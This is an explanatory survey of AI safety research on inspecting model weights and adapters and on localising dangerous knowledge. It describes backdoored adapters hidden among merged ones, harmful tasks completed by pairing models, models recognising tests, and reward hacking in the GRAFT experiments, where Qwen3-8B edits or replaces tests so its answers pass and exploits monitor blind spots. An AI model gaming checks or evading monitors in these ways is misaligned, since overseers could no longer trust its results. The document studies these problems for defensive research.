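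People often combine adapters from strangers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that users can download an adapter and run it immediately without institutional review. It also describes research in which one backdoored adapter could be combined with several useful ones without further training. An inspector would then have to find the backdoor among the legitimate changes and check every matrix, since Bulut's reviewer missed the adapters that changed only the attention weights.

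The base model also matters, because if it already adds 0.5 to s, one adapter is enough to switch the neuron on. The result of an inspection therefore holds only for the base model the inspector used, and people sometimes combine an adapter with a base model it was not made for. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) checked four public adapters intended for a merge on version 0.3 of Mistral-7B-Instruct and found that two listed earlier versions as their base. The changes in both were of normal size, so a check on size alone would have passed them.

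### Behaviour that no weight file contains

A prompt can change a model's behaviour as much as retraining does. Marbut and colleagues tested Mixtral with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before the conversation. With the same weights, Mixtral fully answered 46% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt and 8% when a short one told it to refuse such requests.

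The prompt may change where refusal takes place. Steering with directions from the experts in the layer chosen for normal steering had on average 76% of the full effect without a system prompt, but 46% with safety instructions in the prompt. Most of this decline came from GPT-OSS and Mixtral. Marbut and colleagues suggest that experts hold the refusal learned in training while attention picks up instructions from the prompt, but they have not yet tested attention separately. If they are right, a mark on the experts would cover only one of the two sources of refusal.

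Retrieved documents and saved memories reach the model as text, so they can have the same kind of effect. Suppose a shop's AI assistant looks up the returns policy in a shared file. If an employee changes "30 days" to "60 days", the assistant starts promising customers 60 days. The weights contain the ability to read the policy and the tendency to follow it, but not the return period. An inspector might find that tendency in the weights, which would be useful, but could not find later changes to the file there.

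The effect of a model's output also depends on the tools connected to it. A model might write the same command to send an email in a test, where a program ignores it, and in real use, where a customer receives the email. Nothing in the weights distinguishes these outcomes, unless the model has learned to recognise tests and behave differently in them.

### Systems of several models

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed early on that testing models one at a time, as developers often do, is not enough. They combined a strong model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that refused less often. The strong model did difficult but harmless work, and the weaker model used its output. In one experiment, a pair of models succeeded at 43% of the harmful tasks, although neither model alone exceeded about 3%. The models are now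 old, and another language model judged the results, but a gap that large is unlikely to be a judging error.

The strong model never did anything it should have refused. It had no hidden intention to cause harm, so even a perfect inspection of its weights would not have found one.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a formal version of the problem for AI agents. Each agent has a set of capabilities, and some rules require two capabilities at once. Suppose that

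a and b together give c

and that c is forbidden. An agent with only a can't reach c, and neither can an agent with only b. If they work together, they can. Opening a safe that needs both a key and a code is an everyday example. The paper proves that such a rule is all it takes for two agents that are safe separately to be unsafe together, and that the problem can't arise if every rule needs only one capability.

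The deliberately simple mathematics shows that approving each part can't guarantee a safe system in general, but it doesn't show how often real combinations fail. If an inspector had a complete list of every agent's capabilities and of all the rules, a computer could work out what the agents can do together, but nobody has such lists for language models.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) goes further and argues that safety belongs only to a whole system in use, including the people and organisations around it, so a claim that one component is safe means little without a context. That is reasonable for a claim of safety, but inspecting components is still useful because a backdoor found in one model matters to every system that uses it.

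### What the weights still limit

Whatever the prompt and the tools, each model can do only what its weights allow at each step. This sometimes puts a firm limit on what a combination can do. In a mixture of experts, the router's weights g are positive and add up to 1, so the experts' combined contribution in any direction can't exceed the largest contribution from a single chosen expert. Two experts that each add 0.6 to the French neuron's signal add 0.6 together, because the router averages them, while two adapters that each add 0.6 at full strength add 1.2.

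The amount each adapter adds to the signal can also be limited. If each adapter in a collection adds at most 0.04, any 20 of them add at most 0.8, and the neuron stays off. An inspector could then approve every combination of up to 20 without testing each one. In a real model, though, each layer's outputs feed the next, so adapters in early layers change what later layers receive. A guarantee would have to cover every vector that could result, and the limits would probably become too loose to be useful within a few layers.

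The weights of a whole model limit its behaviour even less. A model that can copy text can produce almost any sentence that appears in its prompt, so its weights hardly restrict what it can write. They do restrict what it can work out without help, but a search engine or a stronger model can provide that help. Limits on access are often more dependable, because a model without access to email can't send emails, whatever its weights contain.

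### When inspecting the parts would be enough

Researchers could test part-by-part inspection by asking inspectors to predict how combinations of adapters behave. They could train several dozen adapters for one open model. Some would contain a complete hidden behaviour, and others would contain half of a behaviour that appears only when two particular adapters run together. The behaviour could be harmless, such as answering in French. One group of inspectors would see the base model and each adapter separately, a second would see the summed weights of each combination, and a third would run the combined model.

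If the first group did as well as the others on combinations of two, three and five adapters, inspecting the parts would be enough for this kind of system. If only the second group did well, weight inspection would still work, but somebody would have to repeat it for every new combination. The researchers should choose some combinations at random and let an opponent choose others, since random selection would rarely pair two matching halves. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the approved random combinations misbehave, they would need to test about 300 of them and see no failures.

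The same design would work for routers and groups of agents. The inspectors would make their predictions, and the researchers would then change the routing, the documents or the available tools. Predictions that were correct only with the original documents and tools would apply only to that setup. Its owner would need a new inspection, or at least new tests, after each change.

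## Training a model so that unsafe behaviour sits in one place

Marks are hard to make and keep partly because nobody chooses where ordinary training puts a behaviour, even when alignment training happens to concentrate it in one place. Some researchers think developers should choose the location of unsafe behaviour in advance. A developer could then delete that part of the model before release, or switch it on only for customers with a good reason to use it.

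### Choosing which weights learn from which text

Most of this work builds on the method in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024). In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by numbers that depend on the example's label, so a developer can stop chosen examples from changing chosen weights. The model still uses all its weights to make each prediction.

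Suppose a model has a general block with one weight, a, and a removable block with one weight, r, and its prediction is a + r. If the right answer on a dangerous example is 1, the loss is

L = ½(1 − a − r)²

and the routed updates, with step size η, are

a ← a + η m_a (1 − a − r)

r ← r + η m_r (1 − a − r)

Ordinary training sets both multipliers, m_a and m_r, to 1. If the weights a and r both start at 0, they rise together until each reaches 0.5, and deleting the removable block removes only half of what the model learned. Gradient routing sets m_a to 0 for examples labelled dangerous. Then a stays at 0, r rises to 1, and deleting the block removes all of what the model learned.

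Cloud and colleagues tried this on a model with 28 million weights that learned from children's stories. They added neurons to the model and routed stories that mentioned trees or forests to those neurons. They then deleted the neurons and repaired the damage with a little more training. When every story was labelled correctly, the effect of data filtering (training from scratch without the forest stories) was harder to reverse than that of routing. When some forest stories had no label, routing removed more of the model's ability to handle forest stories than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories.

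Researchers trained a model with 700 million weights, routing the updates from just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to chosen neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary web text and by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology. After a short repair and retraining on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher on the biology text but only 0.03 higher on web text. The knowledge was partly localised, but the rest of the model had come to depend on the deleted neurons.

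### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced this dependence by switching off the removable weights for some of the safe text during training. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. It treats three kinds of text differently.

| Text | Removable weights during prediction | Weights that learn |
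|---|---|---|
| Labelled dangerous | On | Removable weights only |
| Labelled safe | Off | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | On | All weights |

SGTM also blocks updates to the weights directly. The earlier version blocked gradients as they passed back through the model, which disturbed other weights and still let dangerous text change the MLPs' output matrices.

The main test used a model with 254 million weights and English Wikipedia, with biology standing in for dangerous knowledge. The removable part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. At equal performance on other subjects, the model was worse at biology after deletion than models trained on filtered data. This held even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The method reduced general ability by as much as training with 5% to 6% less compute would.

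Shilov and colleagues then retrained each model until it was as good at biology as a model trained on all the data. This took 92 million tokens of biology for SGTM and for the strict filter, and 85 million for a filter that removed only biology articles. It took only 13 million for RMU, an unlearning method applied to finished models. Some of SGTM's resistance came from its slightly lower general ability. In a comparison that allowed for this, the SGTM model's later progress matched the weaker filter's, so SGTM resists relearning about as well as filtering does.

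SGTM's main advantage is that it tolerates missing labels. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, the researchers tried to remove Spanish while leaving 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Filtering out only the labelled Spanish would have left the model to learn from all 144 million unlabelled tokens.

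Spanish is an easy case because it shares few words with English. The leakage figures may also be too low. Deletion can make a model give Spanish words needlessly low probabilities, which exaggerates how much it has forgotten. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other tests but not in this one.

### Modules for several subjects

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended routing to models with up to five billion weights. Its method, GRAM, adds small modules to every MLP, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of computer code. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

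Roland and colleagues measure a model's performance as the share of an ordinary training run needed to reach the same loss. By this measure, GRAM closely matched filtering in models with 800 million weights, both on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. Larger models without a module fell further behind ordinary models of the same size. But Roland and colleagues acknowledge in their blog post that larger models still know more about the removed subjects than smaller ones do.

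In the 800-million-weight test, about half of the batches on dangerous subjects also updated the general weights, so the separation isn't strict. A developer can lower this share to isolate a subject better, but the model then learns it less well.

When the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data, GRAM scored 0.60 on subjects it was supposed to lack, against 0.85 for filtering. GRAM's score is still far from zero, partly because much of any virology paper is ordinary English that every model can predict. A stricter filter might have done better. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering can work well even with poor classifiers, if developers accept losing more harmless text and have enough compute.

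Low-rank adapters added to a filtered model did about as well as GRAM when labels were correct and only one subject was switched on at a time. GRAM did better when labels were missing or several modules were on together. Both resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, but the simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens per subject. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge even from filtered models.

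An inspector can easily check that a module is missing from a weight file, but the model may have relearned the subject in its remaining weights, as can also happen after pruning. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would preserve the separation. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models and is unsure whether it will.

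A related method requires only a record of where each text came from. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a one-billion-weight model on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each MLP had 500 neurons shared by all articles and a pool of 8,000 others, from which each article used its own random set of 100. Switching off an article's set removed facts found only in that article but kept facts that also appeared elsewhere. The model did as well as an ordinary one on standard language tests.

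This would work better for removing an article at a publisher's request than for removing dangerous knowledge, which often appears in many sources and so ends up in the shared neurons. A single neuron in the pool has no useful label, because about 75,000 articles use it and only the combination of 100 neurons identifies an article.

### Forcing most weights to be zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI leave a model so few connections that each behaviour has to use a small number of them, though they don't choose where a behaviour goes. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually keep fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 remains in their sparsest models.

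They tested the models on 20 simple tasks in Python code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it with the rest of the model held at its average activation. The circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same prediction error.

One circuit closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark. It has 12 nodes, which are neurons or single channels, and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text. These parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so Gao and colleagues think a person could work out the circuit from the weights without knowing the task.

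Another circuit determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. They were right, and similarly capable ordinary models made the same mistakes. Understanding the circuit let them predict a weakness in advance, as weight inspectors hope to do. But the circuit's six main channels have 283 connections, and parts left out of the simplified description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

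A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model of similar ability. Barez and colleagues still consider it a challenge to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a forum post about the work, describes the need to train a special model as a drawback accepted because the resulting circuits are so clean.

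Gao and colleagues therefore also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. Changing one channel in the sparse model and translating the change through the bridge made the ordinary model much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. A second example worked less well. They suggest training a sparse model in this way on a narrow subject such as deception or refusal. In a comment on leogao's forum post about the paper (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo points out that a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than a couple of neurons and attention channels.

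Even the small circuits may be misleading. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, replicated the main results but found signs that the circuits don't match what the full model does. The search also found small circuits for a nonsense task, and some circuits lacked attention patterns that mattered in the full model.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model describe the text where the removal mattered, and checked the description on new text. The descriptions held up for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Sparsity helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still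 have no short description that works.

Limiting the number of active neurons instead of weights also produces small circuits. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active on each token in a small model trained on children's stories. The median circuit for an individual prediction had 12 neurons. When they trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons, much as the superposition view predicts.

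### Behaviour without a clean label

Routing works on much larger models than weight sparsity does, but somebody has to label at least some of the data. Labelling is fairly easy for virology papers and much harder for deception. "All the tests passed" can be true in one transcript and a lie in another, so the right label depends on what happened when the model ran the tests.

A developer could route text about deception instead, but this would isolate knowledge about deception, not a tendency to deceive. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* proposes isolating several kinds of knowledge, including what a model knows about its own values and the hardware it runs on. Removing this knowledge might make it harder for the model to plan against its developers, but it wouldn't necessarily change the model's values.

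Deception also draws on general abilities, such as grammar, planning and understanding other people, that honest negotiation needs too. If the removable part of the model learned all of these, removing it would make the model much less useful. If it learned only the tendency to lie, the remaining model could still lie well when asked. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may necessarily damage others, though they think routing can reduce the damage.

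### Whether unlabelled examples end up in the same place

Cloud and colleagues argue that routing doesn't need complete labels, because once the removable part of the model has learned something about a subject, it also helps to predict unlabelled text on that subject. This reduces the prediction error, so the rest of the model has less to learn, an effect they call absorption.

The model with two blocks shows how this could work. Suppose labelled examples have raised r to 0.8 while a is still 0. Unlabelled examples update both weights, but the remaining error is only 0.2, so each weight gains 0.1 by the time the error disappears. Deleting the removable block then leaves 0.1 of the behaviour. If the developer had filtered out the labelled examples and trained only the general block, the unlabelled ones would have raised a to 1.

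There is some direct evidence that training can draw related material to the same place, even when that material isn't routed or labelled. Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they hadn't routed. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the weights reserved for Spanish. However, the general weights received updates of similar size from both languages in the training data, so update size can't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked into them.

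In the Spanish experiment, as in much of the evidence, labels were left out at random. The errors of a monitor that looks for lies will probably not be random, because it will catch crude lies and miss subtle ones. If the removable part learns only what crude lies have in common, the rest of the model may learn the subtle ones. Roland and colleagues list such non-random errors as an open question.

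In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested monitors with consistent blind spots. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Their method, GRAFT, adds two adapters to a trained model, one of them removable. When the monitor flags an attempt as cheating, only the removable adapter learns from it. Otherwise, both learn. In the main version, the monitor doesn't affect the reward, so the model gains nothing by hiding its cheating.

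In one experiment, Qwen3-8B solved number puzzles in code and could cheat by changing the test that checked its answer. A monitor flagged only attempts that replaced the test with one that always passed. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped using that trick but learned another, which it used in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts during training and almost never after the researchers deleted the removable adapter. Its success rate on puzzles where cheating was impossible was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. With the same two adapters but no routing, the model still cheated about 22% of the time after deletion.

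This is the most relevant result so far for unsafe behaviour, but it provides little evidence about absorption. The undetected tricks never became common during GRAFT training, probably because the model was already earning its reward with the detected one. The removable adapter therefore had little undetected cheating to absorb.

Experiments with a much smaller model come closer to a test. In one, the model earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to its answers, and the monitor missed "indeed". In some of these experiments, the model used undetected tricks throughout training, and deletion still suppressed them, but the researchers had also penalised some flagged attempts. They call their evidence for absorption weak because the updates didn't separate between the adapters as clearly as Shilov and colleagues had reported.

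Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on coding transcripts. Half the transcripts contained cheating, and a random fifth of those were labelled. They then gave the model 99 new tasks with an instruction to cheat. The GRAFT model never cheated, while the original model and a model trained with all the cheating examples filtered out each cheated on about 30% of tasks. Localisation alone can't explain why the GRAFT model cheated less than the original, since deleting what the new training added shouldn't remove a tendency the model already had. The remaining adapter may have learned to counteract the removable one. The differences between methods were less clear without the instruction to cheat, and the researchers trained only one model per method.

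GRAFT can also remove too much or too little. If the full model learns to cheat every time, it produces no honest attempts to learn from. Unflagged honest attempts train both adapters, so deleting one can remove useful skills. And if the detected kind of cheating has too little in common with the undetected kind, the undetected kind stays in the model.
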